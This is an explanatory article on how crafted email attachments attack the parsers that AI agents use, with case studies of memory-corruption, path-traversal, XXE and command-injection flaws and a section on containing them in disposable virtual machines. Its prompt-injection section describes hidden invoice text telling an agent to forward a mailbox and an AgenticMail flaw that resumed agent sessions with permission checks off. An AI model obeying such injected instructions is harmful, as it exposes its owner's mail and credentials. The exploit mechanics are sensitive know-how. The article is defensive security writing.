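# Malicious email attachments and AI agents: how crafted files attack the programs that open them, and how disposable virtual machines contain the damage

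## What an agent does when it opens an attachment

A malicious email attachment is a file that an attacker sends to harm the computer that opens it. For decades, attackers usually needed a person to open the file. Now an AI agent, a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions, can open it instead, and companies use such agents to process invoices, résumés and reports as they arrive. Before the model can read an attachment, ordinary software called a parser has to turn the file's bytes into text or images. An attacker who knows a parser's weaknesses can build a crafted file, which makes the parser misbehave. If the parser runs on a machine that also holds passwords and other people's mail, the attacker may get access to whatever the agent can reach. One defence is to open each file in a disposable virtual machine, a separate computer simulated in software that exists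 for a single job, has hard limits on processor time, memory, disk and duration, and is deleted afterwards.

Companies that connect agents to mailboxes describe in their documentation how agents handle attachments. AgentMail's *Attachments* gives a PDF invoice as an example of what an agent might receive. In a recipe from Nylas, a program receives an automatic notification of a new message, downloads the attachment's raw bytes, and passes the PDF or image to a model that returns structured data, all without anyone clicking anything.

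### From the mailbox to the model

Suppose a supplier emails for the first time and attaches a file named invoice.zip. The archive holds one PDF, with a typed first page followed by a scanned delivery note. Products differ, but a typical agent handles the message roughly as follows.

The message arrives as text because email began as a format for short lines of ASCII characters. *RFC 2045* (Freed and Borenstein, 1996) sets out MIME, the extension that lets mail carry anything else. A MIME message can have several parts, each with its own headers, and the sender writes the file name and content type given there. Base64 encoding rewrites every three bytes of an attached file as four printable characters, which makes the file about a third larger in transit. The agent's email library is the first parser to handle the stranger's data. It has to find where each part begins and ends, read the headers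 and turn the characters back into bytes.

Next the agent saves the attachment. Python's *email* documentation includes a short program that writes each part of a message into a folder, under the filename given in the message. The programmers noted in a comment that applications "should really sanitize the given filename", since a message could otherwise overwrite important files, but the example doesn't do this.

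Since the sender chose the label, the software works out the file type itself. Many formats begin with a recognisable signature, called a "magic number", in their first few bytes. *Countermind* (2025), a proposed security architecture for language models, starts its document checks by comparing that signature with the declared type and the extension. Unstructured, an open-source library that turns documents into text for AI systems, identifies file types with a component called libmagic. A check like this catches a program renamed to look like a PDF, but it doesn't show that the rest of the file is safe. libmagic is also a second parser that reads hostile input.

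A ZIP reader, the third parser, then goes through the archive's list of entries. For each entry, it reads a name, a size and a block of compressed data, then decompresses the data and writes it to disk. This step extracts the PDF.

The fourth parser reads the PDF. *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (Liu and Ming, 2026) lists seven common libraries for this, including pypdf, PDFium and Poppler. Unstructured uses Poppler. A PDF page stores codes that select shapes from a font, so the parser has to work out which letter each code stands for. It looks first for a translation table in the font, then for the names of the shapes, and if both are missing, it treats the raw code as a character number. Each library has its own version of these fallbacks.

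The delivery note is a picture with no text to extract. An image decoder, the fifth parser, expands the compressed scan into pixels, and a text-recognition engine such as Tesseract, the sixth, turns the pixels into letters. The agent then joins the two pages of text and places them in the model's context, the material the model uses to produce its next output. The model receives none of the invoice before this step.

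So six parsers have run, not counting those inside the PDF library for fonts and compressed data. Li (2026) explains in *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* that modern Office files are ZIP archives full of XML, a markup format, and that their specification is more than 5,000 pages long. A zipped Word invoice therefore goes through a ZIP reader twice and then through an XML parser. Unstructured's installation guide recommends LibreOffice, an entire office suite, for Office files.

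The sender decides which of these routes the file takes by choosing its format. With every option installed, Unstructured accepts 26 file extensions, including several that an accounts department may never see in a normal year. Project Zero (2026), Google's team for finding unknown security flaws, found the same problem on Android phones. Google Messages transcribes incoming audio before the user touches the message, and it can use any decoder on the device. One of them, from Dolby, handles film and television formats that Android phones cannot record. The team found an exploitable flaw in this decoder, which a stranger could reach even though almost no legitimate message needed it. They advised removing rarely used decoders from the automatic path, and the same advice applies to an agent that only needs PDFs.

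Some agents show the model a picture of the page instead of extracted text, but software must still parse a PDF to draw it. Li estimates that drawing a document and reading the image costs roughly a hundred times as much as extracting the text, so most agents extract the text. Uploading the file to a model provider moves much of the parsing, and the risk that comes with it, onto the provider's machines. Coding agents instead write and run their own scripts that call document libraries, according to Li, so the owner may not know which parser opened a given attachment.

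### Processes, accounts and the kernel

How much a misbehaving parser matters depends on what the operating system lets it do. Four terms are enough to follow this.

*The Kernel Abstraction*, a textbook chapter on operating systems, defines a process as a running program with restricted rights. Each process has its own memory and needs permission to read another process's memory or use the disk.

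The kernel is the part of the operating system that grants or refuses this permission. It is the lowest layer of software and has full access to the hardware. The processor helps keep ordinary processes from getting the same access. It blocks dangerous instructions while they run, and lifts those checks only when control passes to the kernel at fixed entry points. Because the kernel runs without these checks, an error in it can damage everything on the machine.

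The kernel uses user accounts to identify on whose behalf a process acts. On Linux, every process carries a numeric user ID, which the kernel checks when the process tries to open a file. According to the Linux man-pages' *credentials(7)*, a process that starts another one passes on a copy of its IDs.

A process's privileges are what its account and any special rights allow it to do. The textbook defines the principle of least privilege as giving each part of a system exactly the privileges it needs for its job.

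An agent that opens attachments in the simplest way badly violates this rule. A PDF parser only needs to read one file and write out some text, but if it is a library, it runs inside the agent's process and shares its memory. If it is a separate program such as LibreOffice, it runs under the agent's user ID unless someone has arranged otherwise. If a hijacked parser then tries to read a password file, the kernel cannot distinguish that request from a legitimate one by the agent, because both come from the same user ID.

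### Anyone with the address can send a file

A threat model is a description of who might attack a system and by what means. In the threat model for an agent with a mailbox, the attacker knows the agent's address and can send it as many messages as they like. They control every byte of the attached file, its name, its declared type and the covering note. They have no account on the agent's machine and no access to the agent's AI model.

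Attackers may not know which parsers the agent uses, but that is a weak obstacle. There are only a few popular libraries, all public, and Liu and Ming built test PDFs whose extracted text shows which parser probably produced it. They offer the method to auditors, but an attacker who can get the agent to reply with a summary could presumably use it too.

However, the agent opens every file, without a human click. This can make a bug more severe, as a published flaw in the Unstructured library shows. In versions before 0.18.18, a malicious Outlook message with attachments could make the library write files anywhere on the disk that its process could write. OSV's *CVE-2025-64712*, an entry in a public database of software flaws, rates the flaw 9.8 out of 10 and describes an attack over the network that needs no privileges or user action. MITRE's *CVE-2025-64712*, the official record, adds that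 attackers could automate the attack, though it listed no known exploitation as of February 2026.

A person in the same job may not recognise the supplier, may ask a colleague, or may never get round to the message. Neely (2026), in *Anyone can email your agent (MachineMail)*, compares attacking an agent with the theft of 6.3 billion dollars from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, in which attackers posing as recruiters led a software engineer through months of interviews before the engineer installed a malicious coding assignment. Neely argues that an attack on an agent can run automatically and at scale. As the Binance case shows, people don't reliably stop these attacks either, but they mostly add work and delay for the attacker, who has to persuade each victim afresh. A crafted file needs no persuasion, and one that works against a given version of a parser should work, with some tuning,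 against many of the agents that run that version.

Finding the flaw takes the most work, but Project Zero estimates that a well-resourced attacker could find the bugs for a no-click attack on Android in a matter of person-weeks. The first fix for the Dolby flaw reached an Android device 139 days after the flaw was first reported.

An owner can reduce the risk by accepting mail only from known senders, but an agent that handles invoices from new suppliers, job applications or customer complaints has to accept mail from strangers. The AI Now Institute's *Topline Summary* recommends against any agent that takes in untrusted data while it can run arbitrary code or reach its host machine. An agent that opens attachments on the machine that holds its passwords fits that description. The recommendation is sound for that design, but weaker for one that opens the file on a separate machine holding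 nothing of value.

### Prompt injection and parser exploits

People often run together two attacks that arrive in the same envelope.

Prompt injection works on the model, through text. *Prompt-in-Content Attacks* (2025) describes the indirect form, in which the attacker hides instructions in outside content that the model later processes. The invoice might contain an instruction in white letters to forward the mailbox to another address. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-57495* describes a vulnerability that allowed this kind of attack in AgenticMail, a set of packages that gives coding agents access to email. Any outside message that reached a certain inbox caused the software to resume the owner's agent session with permission checks switched off, and to paste the sender, subject and preview into the prompt. The text could cause harm only if the model acted on it, and a model that recognised the trick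 could have declined.

A parser exploit attacks the software that reads the file and gives the model no instruction to refuse. In the Unstructured case, the library wrote the attacker's file to disk while it was still unpacking the message. This happened before any text reached the model, so a more capable or cautious model would not have prevented the damage. At most, a model that chooses which attachments to open might skip one because the covering note looked odd, but an attacker can easily write an ordinary-looking note.

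The two kinds of attack need different defences. OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, wraps incoming Gmail text in markers that label it as outside content, as OpenClaw Lab's *Gmail PubSub* documents. The markers may make a model less likely to follow instructions in a message, but they do not protect a PDF library from a crafted file. Isolating the parser contains a hijacked process, but injected instructions still reach the model with the extracted text.

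An attack can also work through the extracted text alone. Li made Office files that had no hidden instructions or malformed bytes, but whose extracted text differed from what a person sees in Excel or PowerPoint. Each of the eight chat assistants and coding agents tested was misled by at least one file. Li excludes attacks on the parser itself from the study, and Liu and Ming exclude memory exploitation from theirs.

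A crafted file that targets the software can do harm in three ways. First, it can exploit a parser error that lets the sender's data change what the program does, allowing the attacker to take over the process and act with all its rights. Second, it can carry code that an application runs by design, such as a macro (a small program stored in a document). This works even if the parser has no errors. Third, it can exhaust the machine's resources. A zip bomb, for example, is a small archive that expands to an enormous size. Unless something outside the parser stops it, the ZIP reader will keep writing until the disk is full, leaving no space for other programs.

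## Memory errors: how a crafted file takes over the program that reads it

Before a parser copies a file's contents into memory, it reserves a block of space called a buffer. It often works out the size from numbers in the file, such as an image's width and height, and the sender chose those numbers. If the buffer is too small and the parser keeps writing, the extra bytes overwrite whatever the program stores next to it. This is a buffer overflow, the classic form of memory corruption. Most of the popular parsers are written in C or C++, which don't stop a program from writing past the end of a buffer.

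### A picture whose size wraps around

Suppose the header of an image file gives a width of 65,536 pixels and a height of 16,385, and each pixel takes 4 bytes. The decoder multiplies the three numbers to find out how much memory it needs:

65,536 × 16,385 × 4 = 4,295,229,440 bytes

A careless decoder keeps the result in a 32-bit counter. Such a counter can hold 4,294,967,296 different values, starting at zero, and like a car's odometer it begins again at zero after the highest one. What remains in it is the excess:

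4,295,229,440 − 4,294,967,296 = 262,144

Programmers call this an integer overflow. The decoder now reserves 262,144 bytes, enough for only one row, and starts to write 16,385 rows. Everything from the second row on lands outside the buffer. A check on the width or height alone might pass this file, since neither number is implausible, so the decoder has to check that the product fits.

The stray rows overwrite whatever lies next to the buffer. If that is part of another picture, little happens. But it may be a pointer, a number that gives the memory address of something else, and some pointers hold the address of code that the program will run later. If the attacker's pixels replace one of these, the next time the program uses the pointer, it will jump to an address the attacker chose. Modern systems don't allow ordinary data to run as code, so attackers usually string together pieces of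 code that the program already contains. Once that code runs, the attacker controls the process and has all its permissions.

Most overflows never get this far. In the example, the decoder would try to write about four gigabytes too much, soon reach memory that the process doesn't own, and crash. To gain control, an attacker has to place a useful object next to the buffer and stop the write before it causes a crash. This is the hard part, and for years it limited such attacks to a few well-funded groups.

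### FORCEDENTRY

One of those groups used a wrapped counter against an iPhone. Citizen Lab (2021), a research group that investigates spyware, examined a Saudi activist's phone and found an attack that arrived through iMessage and needed no click. Citizen Lab named the attack FORCEDENTRY and attributed it to NSO Group, which sells the Pegasus spyware. The researchers believed the attack had been in use since at least February 2021. Apple released a fix on 13 September.

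Beer and Groß (2021), of Project Zero, analyzed the captured file. Its name ended in .gif, so iMessage passed it to a routine that makes GIF animations loop. The image library used by that routine identified the format from the file's contents instead of its name, and the contents were a PDF. The PDF held data in JBIG2, a format from the late 1990s for compressing black-and-white scans. JBIG2 stores the shape of each letter once and then lists the places where it appears on the page.

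The decoder used a 32-bit counter to add up the number of shapes from several parts of the file. The attackers chose the parts so that the total wrapped around to a small number, so the decoder reserved too little memory and wrote past the end of it. It would have written more than 32 gigabytes and crashed, but the attackers had arranged the memory so that it stopped writing early. By then the overflow had changed the recorded height of the page, which let later drawing commands read and write far outside the page's memory.

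The attackers still needed to search the program's memory, but JBIG2 has no scripting language. They instead used its drawing commands, which can combine pixels with logical operations such as AND and XOR. With more than 70,000 of these commands, they built the circuits of a small computer inside the image, including registers and a 64-bit adder, and used it to search memory. Because this required no scripts, a filter that strips scripts out of PDFs would not have removed the attack.

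### The WebP flaw

In September 2023 Citizen Lab found another NSO attack, on the iPhone of an employee of a Washington-based civil society organisation. It used a flaw in libwebp, the standard library for WebP images. Isosceles' *The WebP 0day* gave the first detailed explanation of the flaw.

WebP's lossless mode uses Huffman coding, which gives short codes to common values and long codes to rare ones. The decoder reads the lengths of the codes from the file and builds lookup tables from them. Its programmers correctly calculated the largest tables that any valid set of codes could need and reserved that much memory. But the decoder checked whether the codes were valid only after it had built the table, and a certain kind of invalid set produced a table that was too big. As with a counter that wraps around, the programmers had sized the buffer using an assumption about the file that the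 sender could break.

Even a small overflow can let an attacker take over a process. Beer (2025), in *An analysis of the NSO BLASTPASS iMessage exploit*, found that the crafted image caused a single four-byte value to be written past the end of the buffer, and that the attackers had almost no control over that value. The decoder then detected the bad codes and stopped decoding the image. The attackers still took over the process because they had carefully prepared the surrounding memory.

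Apple reported the flaw on 6 September, the WebP team posted a first fix the next day, and Google updated Chrome on the 12th. The public notice described a bug in Chrome, but Cloudflare's *Uncovering the Hidden WebP vulnerability* (2023) pointed out that virtually every application that handles WebP images uses the same library, libwebp. Each application needed its own update, and Android had not yet issued one when Isosceles wrote. Crash logs that Beer obtained later suggest that attackers were still trying to exploit the flaw on iPhones in November, two months after the fix. An agent's owner can easily miss an update like this because Pillow, the usual image library for Python, comes with its own copy of libwebp, which an operating system update doesn't fix.

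### Why file formats are so prone to this

Software often supports file formats long after most people have stopped using them. JBIG2 made sense when storage was expensive, but people largely abandoned it, partly because poor encoders mixed up similar-looking characters and changed the figures in scanned invoices. Apple's PDF software kept its JBIG2 decoder, which came from the open-source PDF program Xpdf, because somebody might still open an old scan. Code this old dates from a time when few programmers expected hostile files, and a project that copies it also copies its errors.

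A file in one format can also contain files in others. The 2023 attack arrived as a pass for Apple's Wallet app, which is a ZIP archive, containing a WebP image named as a PNG. The image's camera metadata had a field for the manufacturer's own notes, which held an Apple property list, a general-purpose format for storing settings. The picture took up about one kilobyte of the 5.5-megabyte file, and the property list took up nearly all the rest. Reading the list made the phone reserve memory almost half a million times, which let the attackers lay out the memory as they wanted. Beer suggests a size limit for such lists, or a strict parser that rejects duplicate entries, which this list was full of.

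The third cause is rarely used features, like the Dolby decoder on Android phones. The FORCEDENTRY attackers could choose among more than 20 image decoders by naming a file .gif. Beer and Groß estimate that these decoders probably contain hundreds of thousands of lines of code. Apple later shortened the list of formats that this route accepts. Such a list has to be checked against a file's actual contents at every layer, because both NSO attacks reached an unexpected parser through a renamed file.

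### Flaws in the virus scanner

A virus scanner that checks attachments before the agent opens them has to parse the files too, so a crafted file can target the scanner. ClamAV (2026), an open-source antivirus engine, fixed 25 numbered vulnerabilities in three releases between July and November 2026.

One of them, CVE-2026-20215, follows the pattern of the oversized picture. ClamAV's parser for 7z archives added up a count from the file, the count overflowed, and the parser reserved too little memory and wrote past the end of it. Every version since 2009 had the flaw. The security firm Trail of Bits and the AI company Anthropic found it together. Another, CVE-2026-76411, didn't need an attachment. With certain phishing signatures loaded, ClamAV could write past a buffer while it processed the web addresses in a crafted email.

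The severity of these flaws is less clear. The advisory for the 7z flaw, reproduced in the Fedora Linux bug tracker entry *CVE-2026-20215 clamav* (Balasubramanian, 2026), states that an attacker could crash the scanner or possibly cause "other expanded impacts". INCIBE's *CVE-2026-20339* (2026) uses nearly the same words for an integer overflow in ClamAV's handling of packed programs. Neither describes a working takeover. But even a crash can help an attacker if the mail system lets messages through whenever the scanner is down.

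Attackers target security products that process email. In September 2026 Cisco confirmed that someone had exploited a flaw in the mail parser of its Secure Email Gateway, as Security NEXT reported in *「Cisco Secure Email Gateway」に脆弱性、悪用も* (2026). The flaw let an attacker inject database commands and could give them full control of the machine without any memory error. A scanner can still catch known malware, but it needs the same isolation as the parser it is meant to protect.

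### Fuzzing, random addresses and safer languages

Developers look for memory errors mainly by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of randomly altered files and watching for crashes. Google (2014) described two years of fuzzing FFmpeg, a library that decodes video and audio, on up to 2,000 processor cores. FFmpeg's developers made more than a thousand fixes as a result.

Fuzzing is poor at finding flaws that appear only when many unlikely conditions are met at once. Google's OSS-Fuzz service had tested WebP's lossless decoder extensively without finding the 2023 flaw. According to Isosceles, a file has to contain four valid tables of the largest possible size to trigger it, followed by a fifth that is invalid in one particular way. If a single bit is wrong, the decoder safely reports an error. After the fix, Google wrote a new fuzzer just for this part of the code, but it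 didn't find the flaw either when Isosceles ran it for a while.

A second defence makes the remaining errors harder to exploit. Operating systems load a program's code and data at random addresses, so an attacker who can overwrite a pointer doesn't know what to write there. The two NSO attacks got around this differently. In FORCEDENTRY, the computer built out of drawing commands found the addresses while running on the phone. In the 2023 attack, the file arrived with the correct addresses in it. Beer's working theory is that the attackers had first made the phone leak them through HomeKit, Apple's system for controlling household devices. A parser that starts as a new program for every file gets fresh addresses each time, which should make an address leaked through one attachment useless for the next, but would not stop a file that finds the addresses while being parsed.

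Memory-safe languages prevent the overflow itself. In Rust or Java, the program checks every ordinary access to a buffer against the buffer's real size. The multiplication in the picture example could still wrap around to 262,144, but the program would stop with an error when it tried to write the second row, so the sender could crash the program but not take control of it. For an agent that only needs text from PDFs, this is a reason to prefer pypdf, which is written in Python, to Poppler or PDFium, which are written in C++.

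The protection has gaps where safe code meets unsafe code. Python's image libraries do most of their decoding in C. Rust lets programmers turn off the checks for a block of code, which software that deals directly with hardware needs to do. ClamAV has been moving parts of its engine to Rust, and one of its November fixes, CVE-2026-76422, was for a bug in which Rust code passed log messages to C code that treated them as formatting instructions. Text from a crafted file could crash the scanner, or expose or corrupt its memory.

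A memory-safe language also doesn't prevent logic errors. Unstructured, a Python library, had a flaw that let an Outlook message write files anywhere on the disk. Python ran the code as written, and no buffer overflowed.

### What AI has changed

Since 2025, AI companies have used language models to find these flaws in large numbers. By August 2025, Google's Big Sleep system had found 20 in FFmpeg, the image converter ImageMagick and other open-source software, according to Techzine's *Google’s AI Big Sleep discovers twenty new security vulnerabilities in open source*. By February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500, and a person had confirmed each one, according to Axios's *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026). One was in Ghostscript, a widely used program for processing PDF and PostScript files. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s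 security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports 22 more flaws that the same model found in the Firefox browser in two weeks.

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, put a program and its source code in an isolated container and asked the model to find a vulnerability. To save money, they first had the model rate each source file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain an interesting bug. One example they give of a 5 is code that parses raw data from the internet, so a model searching this way examines parsers early.

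The model found a flaw in FFmpeg that fuzzers and human reviewers had missed for 16 years. FFmpeg's decoder for H.264 video numbers the pieces of each frame, called slices, and records in a table which slice each block of pixels belongs to. The value 65,535 in that table means that the block belongs to no slice. Real videos use a handful of slices per frame, so the numbers never get that high. A crafted frame with 65,536 slices contains a real slice numbered 65,535, which causes the decoder to treat empty space as a neighbouring block and write outside its buffer. Random changes to ordinary videos are very unlikely to produce such a frame, but someone who reads the code can see that 65,535 has two meanings. Carlini and colleagues think this flaw would be hard to exploit. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, which also found other important flaws, cost about $10,000.

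The totals have grown quickly since then. By 22 May 2026, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 open-source projects and knew of 97 fixes, according to figures Coopersmith (2026) posted in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects, and 629 of the flaws had a fix. The flaws made public so far include a dozen in LibreOffice. In one, LibreOffice did not properly limit the key length stated in an encrypted PDF, so it could write past the end of the buffer for the key. Others are in ImageMagick, the image libraries libvips and OpenEXR, and libexpat, which parses XML.

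Fixing has therefore not kept up with finding. The share of reported flaws with a fix doubled between May and November, from 6 to 12 percent, but the number without one tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,450. VulnCheck (2026), a security company, found that maintainers had fixed only 202 of Anthropic's 26,153 findings, or 0.8 percent, five months into the project. Most of those findings had not reached a maintainer, so the figure reflects the backlog in human checking more than the maintainers' work. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of the findings by November and confirmed 94 percent, so the low fix rate doesn't suggest that most of them are wrong.

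The people who have to write the fixes are often volunteers. *FFmpeg Calls Google's AI Bug Reports "CVE Slop"* (It's FOSS) reports that FFmpeg's maintainers objected when Google's Big Sleep found a bug in the decoder for a 1995 video game. They asked why a company of Google's size would send them problems without solutions. Their complaint about who does the work is fair, but the bug still matters wherever the installed copy of FFmpeg can decode that format. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the download tool curl, had earlier ended its bug bounty programme because he received so many invented AI reports. In his talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), he says the reports are now good but still numerous. Each takes hours or days to assess, and few come with a fix.

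### Defenders, attackers and slow patches

The same models can also attack flaws that maintainers have already fixed, because anyone who understands the code changes in a patch knows where the flaw was. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, gave Claude Mythos Preview 18 security patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine. It produced a working exploit for the first in under an hour and for eight of them within about 12 hours. The typical fix had been public for 19 days before users received it. The model also built eight complete attacks, at about $2,000 each, from 21 Windows patches for which no source code was available.

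These tests targeted a script engine and an operating system kernel, not file parsers, and the Firefox exploits ran against the engine alone, without the browser's other protections. But most of the parsers an agent uses are open source, so an attacker can read their patches as easily as Firefox's.

The usual disclosure rules assume that attackers are slower than this. By convention, as Anthropic explains, researchers keep the details of a flaw private for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a patch appears, so that users have time to update. The patch itself is not delayed. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises an argument by the programmer Anil Madhavapeddy that agents can build an exploit from public clues such as a patch, which makes secrecy less useful and fast releases more important. Sometimes users have no update to install. Bressers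 (2026), in *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, discusses fixes that developers added to a project's main code but left out of the released version, so attackers can read about a flaw that users of that version still have.

Software makers are releasing fixes faster. Canonical, which publishes Ubuntu Linux, moved to a two-week update cycle because of the flaws AI was finding, according to Slashdot's *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs* (2026). Microsoft fixed 622 flaws in its July update and 973 in September's. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that the number of flaws disclosed in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than twice the total for 2025. It also lists outages at Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase and the US aviation authority within a week, which suggest that hurried patches are breaking things. Owners who have seen a patch cause problems may well wait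 before installing the next one. Fedora closed its entry for the ClamAV 7z flaw on 12 August, six weeks after the original fix.

Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to come out ahead eventually, as they did with fuzzing, because developers will use the models to remove bugs before releasing code. They concede that attackers may have the advantage in the short term, which seems likely to last a while for file parsers. Each fix removes an old flaw for good, but only on machines that install it, and publishing the fix makes the remaining machines easier to attack. The owner of a mail agent is in a better position than most because they can drop formats they don't need and update a handful of libraries the day a fix appears. But even a fully updated agent probably runs parsers with serious unfixed flaws, including some that the maintainers already know about, so its owner should plan for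 an attachment taking over a parser.

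## File names, paths and references that a parser obeys

An attachment can also take over a machine without corrupting memory. Files contain names, paths and references to other files, and a parser sometimes passes one of these to another part of the system, which acts on it. If the programmer forgot that the sender chose that name, path or reference, the sender can decide which command runs, where a file is saved or which file the parser opens. Barracuda's mail gateway, the Unstructured library and the text extractor Apache Tika all had critical flaws of this kind, in code written in memory-safe languages (Perl, Python and Java).

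These flaws are usually easier to exploit than memory errors. The attacker doesn't have to arrange the program's memory or find addresses, so a file that works once should work on every machine with the same version and settings. Ordinary fuzzing also tends to miss these flaws, because the program runs as written, with a value the attacker supplied, and doesn't crash.

### A file name that runs as a command

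Barracuda's Email Security Gateway is a device that screens a company's mail for spam and malware. To screen a tar archive, a file that bundles other files, it has to extract the files inside. Its code did this by building a line of text and passing it to a shell, a program that runs text as commands.

If the archive contains a file called report.txt, the line makes the shell run the standard tar program to extract report.txt. But some characters have a special meaning in a shell. A semicolon, for instance, ends one command and starts the next. Barracuda's programmers put quotation marks around the file name, which normally make the shell treat it as plain text, but they didn't check whether the name itself contained a quotation mark. That mark could close the quotation early, and the shell would run the rest of the name as a command, which programmers call command injection. Mandiant, the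 security firm that Barracuda hired to investigate, published the faulty line on Google Cloud's website and found that the injected commands ran with the gateway's own privileges.

The flaw is CVE-2023-2868. Mandiant traced the first malicious emails to 10 October 2022, about seven months before Barracuda discovered the attacks in May 2023. Mandiant calls the group UNC4841, and the FBI's *Suspected PRC Cyber Actors Continue to Globally Exploit Barracuda ESG Zero-Day Vulnerability* links it to China.

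Tenable's *CVE-2023-2868* reports that Barracuda and the FBI both told owners to replace the affected devices. The FBI also told them to isolate the devices immediately and search their networks for connections to a list of suspicious addresses. Replacement is a drastic response to a software flaw, but a patch doesn't remove what an intruder with administrator rights has already installed, and the owner can't rely on what such a device reports about itself.

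Programmers can avoid command injection by starting programs directly instead of through a shell. The operating system can pass a program a list of separate arguments, so a file name arrives as a single argument whatever characters it contains. The program may still mistake a name that begins with a hyphen for an option, so the caller has to mark where the options end.

This matters for agents because document pipelines often run external programs such as LibreOffice or Poppler. A coding agent may also write its own shell command for each attachment. If it copies the sender's file name into that command, it can repeat Barracuda's mistake in code that no programmer reviews.

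### A file name that chooses its own folder

Most programs that save an attachment pick a folder and add the file's name to it. In a path, two dots mean the folder one level up. If a program saves files in /srv/agent/inbox/ and the sender names a file ../../notes.txt, the full path becomes

/srv/agent/inbox/../../notes.txt

The operating system goes up from inbox to agent and from agent to srv, and writes the file as /srv/notes.txt, which is called path traversal. A name that starts with a slash can do the same thing more directly. Python's standard function for joining a folder and a name discards the folder if the name starts with a slash, so a file named /srv/notes.txt would land in the same place. The comment about sanitising file names in Python's sample email program is a warning about this.

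The Unstructured flaw, CVE-2025-64712, was a path traversal in the library's function for Outlook messages. Outlook saves a message as an .msg file, which can contain attachments. The function wrote each attachment to disk under the name given in the message, so that the rest of the library could parse it. Corgea's *Unstructured has Path Traversal via Malicious MSG Attachment* reproduces the public advisory, whose example is a name that leads out of the working folder and into the folder where Linux keeps scheduled tasks.

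An attacker who can write files can often use them to run code. Linux starts scheduled tasks automatically, so an attacker who can add one only has to wait. The advisory also mentions configuration files and Python packages. If the attacker overwrites a package that the agent uses, their code runs the next time the agent starts. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, rated the flaw's technical impact as "total" in an assessment listed by GCVE (2026), a vulnerability database.

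Which files the attacker can write to depends on the agent's account. The attacker can change the system's scheduled tasks only if the agent runs as root, the administrator account to which the kernel allows nearly everything. Many agents in containers do run as root because it is a common default. An agent without root may still own its Python packages and settings, and an attacker can overwrite those. The agent's owner can prevent this by making the agent's code read-only for the account that parses files.

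A program was vulnerable to this flaw only if it called the function with the option process_attachments turned on. The severity rating of 9.8 out of 10 doesn't reflect this condition, because the scoring rules require analysts to assume a vulnerable configuration. But people forward invoices as attached messages, and an agent that has to find the PDF inside one has a good reason to turn the option on. Version 0.18.18 of the library fixed the flaw.

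The simplest defence is for the program to choose the file name itself, saving an attachment as 1.msg, for example, and keeping the sender's file name only as text to display. If it has to keep the original name, it can first work out the final path, with all dots and links resolved, and refuse to write outside the intended folder. ZIP archives need the same care because each entry's name can include folders. Python's ZIP reader removes the double dots, but other libraries may not.

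### A PDF that names other files to read

A flaw in Apache Tika, CVE-2025-66516, let an attacker read files, whereas the flaw in Unstructured let an attacker write them. Tika is an open-source toolkit that extracts text from almost any kind of file, and Security Affairs' *Maximum-severity XXE vulnerability discovered in Apache Tika* describes it as widely used in search indexes and document-processing systems.

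The flaw comes from an old feature of XML. A document can define shorthands, called entities, at the top. A form might define "firm" as "Miller and Sons Ltd", and the XML parser then inserts the full name wherever the shorthand appears. An external entity gives a file path or web address instead, and the parser fetches the contents and inserts them. This is useful for assembling a long manual from separate chapters, but if a stranger wrote the document, the parser opens whatever file or address the stranger named.

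A PDF can contain a form in XFA, a format based on XML. An attacker could put an external entity, which is a reference to a file or URL, into such a form and send the PDF. Tika's PDF module extracted the form and passed it to the XML reader in Tika's core, which followed the reference. The text Tika returned could then include the contents of a file on the machine that ran it. The reference could also point to a server on the company's internal network that the attacker couldn't reach from outside.

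An agent would put this text into the model's context as if it were part of the invoice. If the agent then emailed the sender a summary, or copied the text into a ticket that the sender could see, it might pass on a password. The attacker wouldn't have run any code on the machine, so a security tool that looks for unknown programs would find nothing. But the parser can only read files that its account can read, and files that contain binary data or certain characters often break the XML and cause an error.

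Many people who patched Tika stayed vulnerable. Apache first disclosed the flaw in August 2025 under another number, CVE-2025-54988, and named the PDF module as the affected part. The crafted form entered through that module, but Ubuntu's *CVE-2025-66516* (2025) explains that the faulty code and its fix were in a separate package, tika-core. Java programmers can update the two packages separately, so someone who followed the first notice exactly could install a new PDF module and keep an old core. An automatic check of their packages against the notice would probably have found no problem.

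The corrected notice, *CVE-2025-66516* (Allison, 2025), came in December. It listed tika-core versions 1.13 to 3.2.1 as vulnerable, along with tika-parsers, which held the PDF code in the 1.x versions. Users needed tika-core 3.2.2 or later. The lesson for an agent's owner is to update all of a parser's packages together, even when an advisory lists only one.

The more lasting fix is to turn off external entities. Hardly any emailed document needs them, and most XML readers have a setting to disable them, but that setting has to be correct in every XML reader the agent uses. Word and Excel files also contain XML, and a single pipeline may include several readers by different developers.

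### Two attacks on Cisco's mail gateway

Within a month in the autumn of 2026, Cisco disclosed two flaws that attackers had exploited in its Secure Email Gateway, which does the same job as Barracuda's device. One was a close relative of command injection, and the other was a path traversal flaw. Either flaw let someone without an account run commands as root by sending an email through the gateway.

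The first flaw, CVE-2026-76461, is the one Security NEXT reported. Cisco disclosed it on 14 September. Cisco (2026) traced it to the email-parsing code, which passed text from a message into SQL, the language programs use to query databases. The mechanism resembles Barracuda's. A program builds a line of SQL around a value, such as a sender's address, and a value containing the right characters can end the intended statement and begin a new one. The flaw affected every gateway that ran a vulnerable version, whatever its settings.

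An attacker still has to get from the database to the operating system. Cisco advised administrators to search their mail logs for a PostgreSQL command that starts an outside program and sends data to it. The attackers presumably used this command to reach the operating system. PostgreSQL, a popular database, allows it only to superusers and to accounts that an administrator has given a special right. If the attack worked this way, the email parser was using a database account with far more power than it needed to store facts about messages.

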